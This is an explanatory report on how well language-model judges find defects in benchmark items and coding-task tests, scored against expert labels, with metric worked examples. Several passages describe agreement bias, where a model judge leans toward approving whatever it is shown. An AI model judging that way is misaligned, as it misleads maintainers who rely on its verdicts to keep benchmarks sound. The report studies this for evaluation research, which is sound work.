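# How reliably language models judge tests and benchmark items, and how to check their verdicts

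## What the models judge and how their verdicts are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure what an AI system can do. Each question or task comes with a way to grade it, such as an answer key or a set of automatic tests. Both the items and the grading end up containing mistakes, and the score then partly measures those mistakes. Software teams have a similar problem with test suites, which are sets of programs that check whether the software works correctly. Teams run the suite after each change to a program, but a pass is reassuring only if the suite would have failed had the change broken something.

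Checking tests and benchmark items by hand takes many hours of skilled work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours settling the suspect cases in one coding benchmark of 731 tasks. Benchmark builders therefore often give at least the first reading to a language model, called a judge, which returns a verdict on whether an item or test suite is sound. Experiments can test how far to trust a judge, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the judge examines, what flaws that material can have, and what the scores mean.

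### Two forms of benchmark item

A benchmark item is one question or task together with everything used to grade it. The simplest kind is a question with an answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, into a problem, a final answer and a rationale (the question writer's worked solution). It counts a problem as valid if it is consistent and specific enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units and format. The rationale isn't used in grading, but if it reaches a different answer from the key, the item has a flaw somewhere.

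Coding tasks have more parts, and most follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. *SWE-bench* started from about 93,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 open-source Python projects. It kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. Of these, 2,294 became tasks because they installed and ran without errors and their code change made at least one failing test pass. Each task uses the text of the issue as the instructions, the code change as the reference solution, and the changed tests for grading. It also includes an environment, the installed software in which everything runs. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a solver is given the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.

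The hidden tests are of two sorts, which Jimenez and colleagues identified by running the tests once before applying the reference solution and once after. Fail-to-pass tests failed the first time and passed the second, so they check the behaviour the repair should change. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check the behaviour the repair should leave alone. A solver's patch (its proposed edit to the code) succeeds only if every test of both sorts passes. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that the labels describe a test relative to one particular pair of program versions, and can be determined only by running the tests, not by reading their source code.

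In SWE-bench, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests are a weaker guard against breakage than they look, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' full test suites on patches that had counted as correct from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

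Another reason a long list of passing tests is weak evidence is that the suite may have low test adequacy, meaning that it doesn't reliably tell correct software from faulty software. The traditional stand-ins for adequacy are coverage measures. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) divides these into structural measures, which count the statements or branches that the tests execute, and specification-based measures, which take their targets from a formal description of the behaviour. But a test can run a changed statement without checking the behaviour the change affected, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. The more direct approach is to plant small faults, called mutants, in the code and see whether any test fails.

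### How an item goes wrong

Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. A grader can therefore go wrong by rejecting correct work or by accepting incorrect work, and most of the defects below cause one of these errors.

A benchmark item can have a wrong key, meaning that the answer stored as correct is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Besides keys that point to the wrong option, they found questions with no correct option and questions with several. Some errors in College Chemistry arose because questions that ran over several lines in the source ended up with part of the question as option A and with option D missing. In a coding task, the equivalent of a wrong key is a reference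 solution that computes the wrong thing. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) distinguishes a bad key from bad grading, where the scoring procedure can give the wrong result even if the stored answer is right.

Some items have ambiguous or underspecified instructions. One MMLU question refers to a model in "equation 16", but there is no equation 16. In coding tasks, the problem is usually subtler. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the algebra library sympy whose pull request fixed three issues. The instructions describe only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a solver who follows the instructions exactly fails.

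*Overly strict tests* reject some correct solutions because they check how the author happened to write the fix. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention. A solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that requires a warning message word for word, although the maintainers settled on that wording in a discussion the solver never sees.

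A strict test and a thin instruction are hard to tell apart, because both are mismatches that an editor could fix by changing either the test or the instructions. Two reviewers can therefore agree that an item is broken and still classify the fault differently. Dan and colleagues never edited a test to fit its instructions. They reworded the instructions where that was enough, and discarded the task where the test checked how the reference patch was written. In one task, the test expected the app name `Sample`, but a literal reading of the instructions gave `Sample.app`. No earlier run had solved the task, but all five systems they tried did once the instructions said to drop the suffix. The terms have also changed. OpenAI's early 2026 audit used the terms "narrow" and "wide" tests, and its July follow-up, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, renames these overly strict tests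 and underspecified prompts.

*Low-coverage tests* accept incorrect solutions. One task in Dan and colleagues' set asks for a new cache, but its tests cover only the error paths, so a read function that always returns false and a write function that does nothing both pass. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task from the web framework Django. The tests check the direct output of a text-escaping function but not the link-making code that depends on it, so a patch that fixes only the visible symptom passes.

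A broken environment can determine the score whatever the solver does. Dan and colleagues discarded one task because a piece of security software was missing, so a test was skipped and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That figure is not a defect rate, because for 223 of those tasks the only individual change was to grading files, often just to stop a script from running the entire repository's tests, and another 15 had rewordings that fixed no defect. The number of defective items depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as a defect.

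*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two ideas from psychology to explain why careful authors miss overly strict tests: solution fixation, where people anchor on the solution they already have, and the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing what one knows. The author of a task has the reference solution in mind, so its arbitrary choices look obvious. This interpretation fits the cases well, but the paper's audit does not test it. Benchmark builders usually validate a task by confirming that the reference solution passes the tests, which is expected because the same people wrote both for the same change. That check can't expose an overly strict test, because doing so takes a second correct solution that looks different. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks that depend on unguessable names, but the pylint task still got through.

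Some defects are also inconsistencies between files. Tu and colleagues found a data-analysis task whose instructions name one input file while the reference solution reads another. Each document looks fine when read alone, and several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

### What goes into the prompt, and what comes out

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define a language-model judge as a function:

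E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation (a single candidate, a pair or a list), C the criteria, X the thing under judgement and R an optional reference. The function, named by the E on the left, returns a result Y, an explanation E and feedback F. A judge grading a solver's answer relies on the reference solution as R, but when it audits a benchmark item, the reference solution becomes part of X because it may itself be faulty.

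A structured prompt, such as the one Tu and colleagues publish, fills in these slots explicitly. Theirs supplies the instructions, the reference program and the grading script with line numbers, a description of the input data and details of the environment. The criteria are 14 defect types under four headings (reference solution, grading, instructions, environment), which the model works through in a fixed order. For each finding, the model must cite a file, line numbers and a snippet of code, rate the severity on a four-step scale and give a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops any finding with a confidence under 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence figures are not calibrated, so findings marked 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time.

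Two of their rules affect scoring by defining what counts as one finding. If one repair would resolve two findings, the model must report them as one. If a repair could resolve half of a finding and leave the other half, the model must split it. Without such rules, a verbose judge can score better or worse than a terse one just because it groups the same observations differently.

The verdict scale needs a "cannot tell" option. Zhai and colleagues could not establish the validity of 689 of their 2,500 exam questions, about 28%, even after expert review, model cross-checks and attempts at repair. Some questions needed a specialist they didn't have, and experts disagreed on others. A judge that must answer yes or no on such items has to guess, and nobody can tell from the scores which answers were guesses. Tu and colleagues' prompt partly addresses this by letting the model file a "warning"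 where it can't demonstrate harm. Human reviewers have used graded scales for similar reasons. For SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset it released in 2024, OpenAI asked three developers to rate each problem from 0 to 3, kept the most severe rating and removed any problem where that rating was 2 or above.

A model can do all of this in a single call, with one prompt going in and one report coming out, as in Tu and colleagues' set-up. An auditor agent is a judge that can open files and run commands before it answers. OpenAI used such agents in its July 2026 audit, on the sensible grounds that an instruction that looks ambiguous is often clear to anyone who reads the neighbouring code. In a single call, the judge has only the text in the prompt. Other designs fall between these two. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes an audit in which a model reads the issue, the reference patch and the official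 tests together and excludes tasks with weak or implementation-dependent tests. Dan and colleagues ran one audit in which an agent compared files without executing anything, and another in which a model studied the failed runs of strong coding agents. The first audit produced 161 suspect tasks. The second produced 54, of which 39 were new. Some of the 39 may not be real defects, but the result suggests that some problems are hard to see until a capable solver writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

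### Scoring the verdicts

Throughout, "positive" means that a defect is present, and a flag is a verdict that an item is defective. Suppose 250 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are defective, a base rate of 25%, and a judge reviews every item. Its recall, the share of defective items that it flags, is 0.6, so it flags 150 and misses 100. Its specificity, the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged, is 0.9, so it leaves 675 of the 750 sound items unflagged and raises false alarms on the other 75.

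That makes 225 flags, of which 150 are right. Precision, the share of flags that point to real defects, is 150/225, or 67%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (150 + 675)/1,000, or 82.5%.

A judge that approves every item without reading it has an accuracy of 75%. The real judge found 150 defects, yet its accuracy is 82.5%, only 7.5 points higher. Accuracy also can't distinguish it from judges that behave quite differently, as the second, third and fourth rows below show.

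| Judge | Base rate | Recall | Specificity | Flags | Defects missed | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 25% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 250 | undefined | 75% | 0 |
| The example | 25% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 225 | 100 | 67% | 82.5% | 0.52 |
| Flags sparingly | 25% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 75 | 175 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.39 |
| Flags eagerly | 25% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 375 | 25 | 60% | 82.5% | 0.60 |
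| The example, few defects | 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 125 | 20 | 24% | 88.5% | 0.29 |

A maintainer who wants a clean benchmark and has engineers to check the flags would choose the eager judge, while one who plans to delete flagged items without reading them might prefer the sparing one. The top row matters because language models may lean towards that behaviour. A judge with agreement bias tends to approve what it is shown, which barely lowers its accuracy when most items are sound.

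Cohen's kappa is the usual attempt to discount agreement that would arise by chance. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors in models that interpret satellite images, uses the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.825 in the example, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to whether the items are defective. The judge flags 22.5% of items and 25% are defective, so p_e = 0.225 × 0.25 + 0.775 × 0.75 = 0.6375. Kappa is then 0.1875/0.3625, or about 0.52. A judge that approves every item has a kappa of exactly 0. The human annotators whom Gema and colleagues compared on five error-ridden MMLU subjects had kappas between 0.64 and 1.0 on whether a question contained an error.

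One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the base rate, as the bottom row shows. The judge there has the same recall and specificity as in the example, but the base rate is 5% instead of 25%. Kappa falls from 0.52 to 0.29 and precision from 67% to 24%, so about three in four flags are false alarms. Accuracy rises to 88.5%, though approving everything would score 95%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticizes kappa for this dependence, and also because it measures consistency between two raters when the aim is to match a known truth. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.75 at either base rate.

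Base rates do vary this much between real benchmarks. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, while OpenAI estimates that around 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. A precision or kappa from one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another. Recall and specificity carry over better, provided the defects are of similar kinds and about as hard to spot. The share of flagged items also has to be corrected for the judge's errors before it can be read as a defect rate. The judge flags 22.5% of items in the example, where 25% are defective, and 12.5% in the bottom row, where 5% are.

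Papers also differ in which verdict they call "positive". If a paper treats a sound item as positive, its recall is what this report calls specificity, and its precision is the share of approved items that are sound, which is 675 of 775, or 87%, in the example. A paper could therefore report a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.87 for the same judge, and a reader could easily overlook that the judge misses 40% of defects.

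A flag can also be right by luck, when the judge flags a defective item but cites a harmless quirk instead of the actual fault. A stricter score, the root-cause match, counts a flag only if it identifies the real defect. Tu and colleagues score their auditors this way, with a middle grade for findings that identify the right area but not the exact fault. They avoid calling the share of findings that match a known defect "precision", because an unmatched finding may be a real defect that the experts missed.

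## Verdicts on exam-style questions compared with expert labels

A straightforward way to test a model's judgment is to have experts label questions as sound or defective, give the model the same questions without the labels, and compare the verdicts. Exam-style questions suit this test because the whole item usually fits into one prompt. But the result is only as reliable as the experts' labels, which become less reliable as the questions get harder.

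### MMLU-Redux

MMLU-Redux contains the 5,700 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues re-annotated, 100 chosen at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the answer key gave the right one. They also searched the web for the question's original source and compared its answer with the key, but made the final decision themselves. If they found no source, they looked for evidence elsewhere, such as in textbooks and on government websites. If they were still unsure, they could mark the question as needing more expertise.

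The errors were very unevenly spread across subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions were defective, while nine subjects had no defects. Some labels were also debatable. For a Global Facts question about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, the experts found one source that supported the answer key and another that contradicted it.

Gema and colleagues then asked four models of the time to find the defects. Each model received a question, its options and the key, and had to answer "ok" or "not ok". The simplest prompt gave only a short instruction, while others added two examples of each kind of error, a checklist that followed the experts' own steps, or five passages retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web pages. They call the checklist version "chain of thought" prompting, which normally means the model reasons in writing before it answers. But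 the published prompt has the model fill in the checklist on one line without any explanation, so it had little room to work out the answer itself.

The scores include recall and F2, which combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Each cell below gives recall and then F2, in percent.

| Judge | Short instruction | Checklist with examples | Short instruction with Wikipedia passages |
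|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 27 / 28 | 49 / 40 | 83 / 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 / 24 | 47 / 37 | 57 / 37 |
| GPT-4o | 29 / 28 | 38 / 31 | 35 / 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 / 9 | 25 / 23 | 23 / 21 |

The 83% recall came with many more false alarms. The Wikipedia passages tripled Claude 3 Opus's recall but raised its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, only from 27.0 to 28.7.

Flagging every question without reading it would score almost as well on F2 as the best prompts did. The scores for the prompts without retrieval are plain averages over ten subjects, in which about 15% of the questions are defective. Based on the paper's error counts, flagging everything would average about 39, while the best prompt without retrieval scored 40 and the best with retrieval scored 42. The gap is small partly because F2 rewards flagging many questions. On F1, the best judge scored 35 and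 flagging everything would score 24, so the models were of some use, but they were far from able to clean a benchmark.

Small score differences between the prompts mean very little. College Mathematics has one defective question out of 100 and counts for a tenth of the average, so a single verdict can move a judge's average recall by ten points. Some of the detailed scores also contradict each other. GPT-4o with the short instruction has an F1 of 0 and an F2 of 87 on Virology, which is impossible because both scores are zero if the judge finds no defective questions and above zero if it finds any.

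Song and Park (2026) ran a newer test against the same labels in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They tried two ways to find the nine defective questions among 373 that also appear in MMLU-Redux. The first method replaced the wrong options with city names, which should make the right answer obvious, and flagged the questions that small open models still got wrong. It flagged two questions, both correctly. The second method asked GPT-4o-mini whether the question and its options were clear. Together, the two methods flagged 11 questions, four of them correctly, for a recall of 44% and a precision of 36%. Accuracy was 96.8%, slightly below the 97.6% that a judge would get by approving every question.

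Nine defects are too few for a reliable estimate, as Song and Park acknowledge. GPT-4o-mini also had no category for a wrong key, so it couldn't directly report one of the most important defects. It's a small model from 2024, as dated as the four in the original test. Neither study shows how well the best models of late 2026 would do on MMLU-Redux.

### Finding suspects from other models' answers

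An alternative to checking every question with a judge is to look at which models got which questions right. Popular benchmarks come with this record, and a defective question often leaves a strange pattern in it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use these patterns to pick out suspect questions before anyone reads them.

Their argument starts from the common practice of summing up a model's performance in one average score. If that score captures everything relevant about the model, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must have the form

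P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model then has a better chance on every question. It follows that models which get one question right should also tend to get any other question right, or at least shouldn't do worse on it. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right breaks this rule, and a wrong key can easily produce that pattern.

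Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how poorly they correlated with the rest, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because the method needs many different models to work well. It can also flag sound questions, because real benchmarks test several skills and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

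One of the nine was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An earlier revision had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, and the new review found 16 more. The earlier revision didn't count faults in the automatic grading, which may explain some of the difference. Still, if a judge had correctly flagged those 16 questions, they would have counted as false alarms when scored against the earlier labels.

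The second part of the method is a judge, which receives the question, the answer key and several models' answers, and decides whether the item is valid. If not, it classifies the fault as an ambiguous question, a wrong key or a grading fault, and gives a short justification for a human expert to check. Truong and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the judge and report a precision of 98%.

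That number deserves a lot of caution. The test used the first 100 questions of GSM8K, not the ones the statistics had flagged, so it doesn't show how well the two stages work together. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, and 93% of those were grading faults. In one example, the correct answer was 7 dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A judge that can see both the key and the rejected answer only has to notice that they are the same number. By the paper's percentages, the sample had just one ambiguous question and one wrong key, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether o1 can find those kinds of faults.

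The 98% precision is also hard to reconcile with the sample. A judge that found all 30 invalid questions and raised one false alarm would have a precision of 30/31, or 97%, and with no false alarms it would have 100%, so no single run can give 98%. The figure could be an average over several runs, or it could be accuracy, meaning that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right. Neither the main paper nor Stanford AI Lab's summary gives the judge's recall, so a reader can't tell whether o1 found nearly all of the faults or only the most obvious ones.

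### An audit with no judge

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, rely on the answer patterns alone to decide which items to flag. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. Their test-takers were 114 language models, and their material was 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they describe the chance that a model agrees with the key by a curve:

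P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the curve changes with ability. The curve runs from c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, to d, the chance that a very strong model does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always get it right. If the key is wrong, strong models give a different answer and d falls towards 0.

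They first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better, so that bad keys wouldn't distort the scale. They then fitted each item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, because estimating d directly for each item proved unstable. With d at 0, the curve slopes downwards, meaning that stronger models agree with the key less often. If that curve fit better, they flagged the item.

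The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items left after filtering. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. Most of this accuracy comes from disagreement among strong models. A much simpler ranking, by how often the ten most able models gave an answer that differed from the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure.

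The 3% error rate among unflagged items allows a rough estimate of recall, which flagged items alone can't provide. About 708 of the 874 flags were right, but 3% of the other 18,290 items is roughly 550 more defects, so the method found only about 56% of the total. The section on estimating defect rates returns to why unflagged items need sampling.

Land and Bikel based these figures on GPT-5.4's labels rather than experts', because reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. GPT-5.4 labelled the items after reading other models' arguments for and against the key. People checked the items with the strongest signals, as well as 27 items on which every model except the specialised reward models (which score responses) had disagreed with the key. Only GPT-5.4 reviewed the unflagged items. In the hand check, GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when "subjective" would have been the better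 label. If it did the same among the unflagged items, the true figure is above 3% and recall is below 56%.

There's also some circularity, since GPT-5.4 is a strong model and the method looks for items where strong models reject the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, so the ranking doesn't depend much on GPT-5.4's own answers. This check can't rule out a mistake that most strong models share.

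The 81% is also limited evidence about exam questions, because only 32 of the 874 flags fell on ordinary multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The rest were in benchmarks where a model picks the best of several responses, and where the labels often came from mechanical rules. The errors in exam questions were easier to identify. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150, because the reference solution in effect counts one apple a day for Nancy. The correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

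Another question asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but a later benchmark's ten-option version marks 198.7 as correct. A third benchmark then copied the mistake. A judge with a calculator could catch either error just by solving the problem and comparing its answer with the key.

### Questions that may be too hard for the judge

Having a model solve each question and comparing its answer with the key works much less well on expert-level questions, because when the two disagree on a hard question, the model is more likely to be wrong than the key. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and the model never agrees with a wrong key. If the model solves 95% of the questions that have correct keys, 69% of its disagreements are due to wrong keys. If it solves only 30% of those questions, that share falls to 14%.

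Using answers from more models doesn't necessarily help. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They assumed that GPQA's keys were correct rather than try to judge them without specialists, so they counted all six as false alarms. On these questions, weaker models seemed to guess at random while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't show whether the key or the models are wrong.

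According to a note in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of research-level mathematics. After a human review, it released a corrected set in June, with 135 of the 350 problems revised and 12 removed, or 42% in all. Even if every flag was right, the AI-assisted review missed around 30 of these 147 problems, so its recall was at most about 80%. Recall could be much lower, because the totals don't show how many problems both reviews found faulty. On the other hand, some of the errors that people found may have been too minor to count as fatal, so recall for fatal errors alone could be higher.

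When experts are scarce, a judge can be scored against a stronger model instead. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, did this with Omni-Judge, a small model that decides whether a solver's answer matches the reference answer. The test treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct and measured how consistently Omni-Judge agreed with them. A high score therefore shows only that Omni-Judge is a good substitute for GPT-4o. If both accept the same wrong answer, the test counts it as a success. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses Omni-MATH 2, a cleaned and filtered version with 4,181 problems, but better problems don't solve this, because a grader can still misread the solution to a sound problem.

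Zhai and colleagues used model answers as evidence in their audit of Humanity's Last Exam, after earlier independent audits had reported ambiguous questions, wrong answers and rationales that contradicted the answer key. Outside specialists first gave separate verdicts on each problem, answer and rationale. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and the auditors compared their answers with the key. A model reaching the key independently supports it, but failure on every attempt is weaker evidence against it, because the question may simply be very hard. Internal experts weighed the specialists' verdicts and the model results, and made the final decision.

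The auditors passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and another 1,143 after repairs. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose or combined them. On the questions where the problem or the answer key had been wrong, eight models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the revision. This suggests that most of the repairs were good, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because the auditors had also used models' answers to help decide which questions to repair and how.

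The auditors left the other 689 questions undecided, so there is no settled label to compare a judge's verdict with. Where they did so because experts disagree, that disagreement limits how far any manual review can validate a judge. Leaving these questions out makes the test easier to score, but they are probably the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

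## Verdicts on coding tasks compared with engineers' reviews

The closest thing to a correct verdict on a coding task is the opinion of software engineers who have read the instructions, the tests and the reference solution. OpenAI has commissioned three large reviews of this kind, and several studies have since scored model judges against the first. The engineers often disagreed, so a judge's score depends partly on how researchers combined their votes into one label.

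### What the engineers found

In 2024, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Applicants first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own team had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue text was underspecified and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They did not rate whether tests were too lenient, though they could report such tests in a free-text field.

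Because one severe rating was enough to fail a task, 38.3% of tasks counted as having underspecified instructions and 61.1% as having unfair tests. After also counting other major faults, OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks, though it acknowledged that the filter probably removed too many. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automatic judges, used only the tasks on which all three developers agreed. Its counts show how much the one-vote rule matters. At least one developer called about 650 tasks underspecified, but all three did so for only about 60. For unfair tests, the figures are about 1,040 and 320. A severe rating from only one developer could be a careless mistake or a real problem that the other two missed.

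Tests can also be faulty when every reviewer has approved them. The three developers had all accepted the tests of about 660 tasks. Two of the study's authors reviewed these tasks and removed 148, or 22%, mostly because the tests required an exact error message that wasn't in the instructions. They also removed 34 tasks from the set for judging instructions, typically because essential information was behind an external link. In one issue from the plotting library matplotlib, the writer asks what the parameters `False, 1` are, but the code in question appears only in a screenshot.

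In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material issues in 59.4% of the tasks. Overly strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks, tests of behaviour that the instructions never mention affected 18.8%, and other faults affected 5.1%.

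OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so if the second review was right, at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was defective even though three developers had approved every task. The true figure could be well above 16%, since the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks and the recheck covered only the faults they reported. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

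### Judges scored against the 2024 labels

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automatically collected more than 21,000 coding tasks. That was far too many for engineers to read, so the team trained an open model, Qwen 2.5-72B-Instruct, to predict engineers' 2024 ratings from the issue, the reference solution and the tests. They held back 413 examples to test the model. A high score means a defect, except for complexity, where it means the task takes more than an hour.

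| Criterion | High scores among the 413 | Accuracy of always answering "low" | Before training: accuracy / recall | After training: accuracy / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue clarity | 84 | 80% | 80% / 26% | 79% / 20% |
| Test correctness | 180 | 56% | 60% / 12% | 67% / 42% |
| Task complexity | 100 | 76% | 68% / 78% | 81% / 71% |

The trained model judged issue clarity with 79% accuracy, slightly below what a judge would score by calling every issue clear. It missed four in five of the unclear issues, and fewer than half of the issues it flagged were unclear. Training helped more with judging the tests. Recall of unfair tests rose from 12% to 42%, though the model still missed most of them. Specificity fell from 97% to 85%, which means it wrongly flagged more fair tests.

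Newer models were no better at judging whether issues were clear in a follow-up from the same group. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the issue text and scored them against the most severe of the three ratings. The judges found between 5% and 24% of the underspecified issues. GPT-5.2 found 18% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 16%, though at least 80% of the issues each model flagged were underspecified.

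Some of that shortfall comes from the label itself, since a single severe rating was enough to make an issue "underspecified". It is fairer to compare the judges with one developer measured against the same label. Of the roughly 650 tasks labelled underspecified, about 590 had one or two severe ratings rather than three. The average developer therefore flagged between 40% of the 650, if all 590 had one severe rating, and 70%, if they all had two. This comparison favours the developers, because their own votes helped to set the label, but the eight judges were still far more lenient than a typical developer. That is consistent with agreement bias, although an unclear instruction to the judge could have the same effect.

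The verdicts depended on the prompt. Badertdinov and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite their prompt with extra advice, and the recall of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 24% to 40% while its precision fell from 75% to 66%. When they instead added the reference solution and the tests to the original prompt, recall fell from 24% to 10%. Perhaps an issue looks clearer alongside its solution, much as it does to the person who wrote the task.

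They also combined three models by consensus, which gave a precision of 88% and a recall of 6%. Those figures only make sense if all three models had to flag an issue. But the pipeline that built their dataset kept a task only if all three models rated it adequate, so a single flag was enough to remove it. The 88% precision therefore doesn't seem to apply to the filter they used, which should catch more defects and raise more false alarms than consensus did.

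### Why a plain prompt finds so little

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removes the contested labels, which should make judging easier. Its Python test set for test quality has 165 tasks, 56 with inadequate tests and 109 with adequate ones. The study calls test quality "test coverage", but its main examples are overly strict tests. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model, in six set-ups. The counts are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

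| Set-up | Defects found (of 56) | False alarms (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Plain prompt with three similar labelled tasks | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Code, exploring the repository | 11 | 5 |
| Codex, exploring the repository | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE, a fixed rubric plus repository context | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel, lessons drawn from past labels | 52 | 23 |

ExLabel is the study's own method. For each task in a training set, the model predicts a label, compares it with the developers' label and writes down a general lesson. When it judges a new task, it retrieves the most relevant lessons.

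One case suggests why this helped. A Django task is to add a warning that an old template filter is deprecated, and the tests require the exact wording of that warning. The plain judge treated the tests' match with the reference solution as a sign of good tests. Codex and Claude Code searched the repository, found other tests that check exact warnings, and concluded that this was normal practice. ExLabel retrieved a lesson about tests that reject reasonable alternatives, and flagged the task.

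All the judges had the information they needed, and their errors came from applying the wrong standard. A test suite that is ordinary for a software project can still be unfair as a grader, because the project's developers only needed it to check the fix they had chosen. A judge that doesn't account for this will approve most strict tests, however much of the repository it reads.

The manual cleaning probably improved ExLabel's results a little. It removed tasks that the developers had accepted despite an exact error message. A judge that had learned to flag such messages would have flagged these tasks, and the flags would have counted as false alarms. The method also did much worse outside Python. On a test set covering seven other languages, with two annotators per task, ExLabel with the same model found 37 of 62 defects but raised 86 false alarms, so only 30% of its flags were correct.

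Two judges can also disagree because they check for different things. *PAIChecker* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a pull request matches the issue it is linked to, whereas SPICE imitates the 2024 ratings. On 644 tasks that both tools examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with 78 in common. Unrelated flags would overlap on about 62 tasks, so the agreement is barely better than chance (a kappa of about 0.1). This doesn't show that either tool does its own check badly, but neither works as a general quality filter, because SPICE missed 203 of the 281 tasks PAIChecker flagged, and PAIChecker missed 65 of SPICE's 143.

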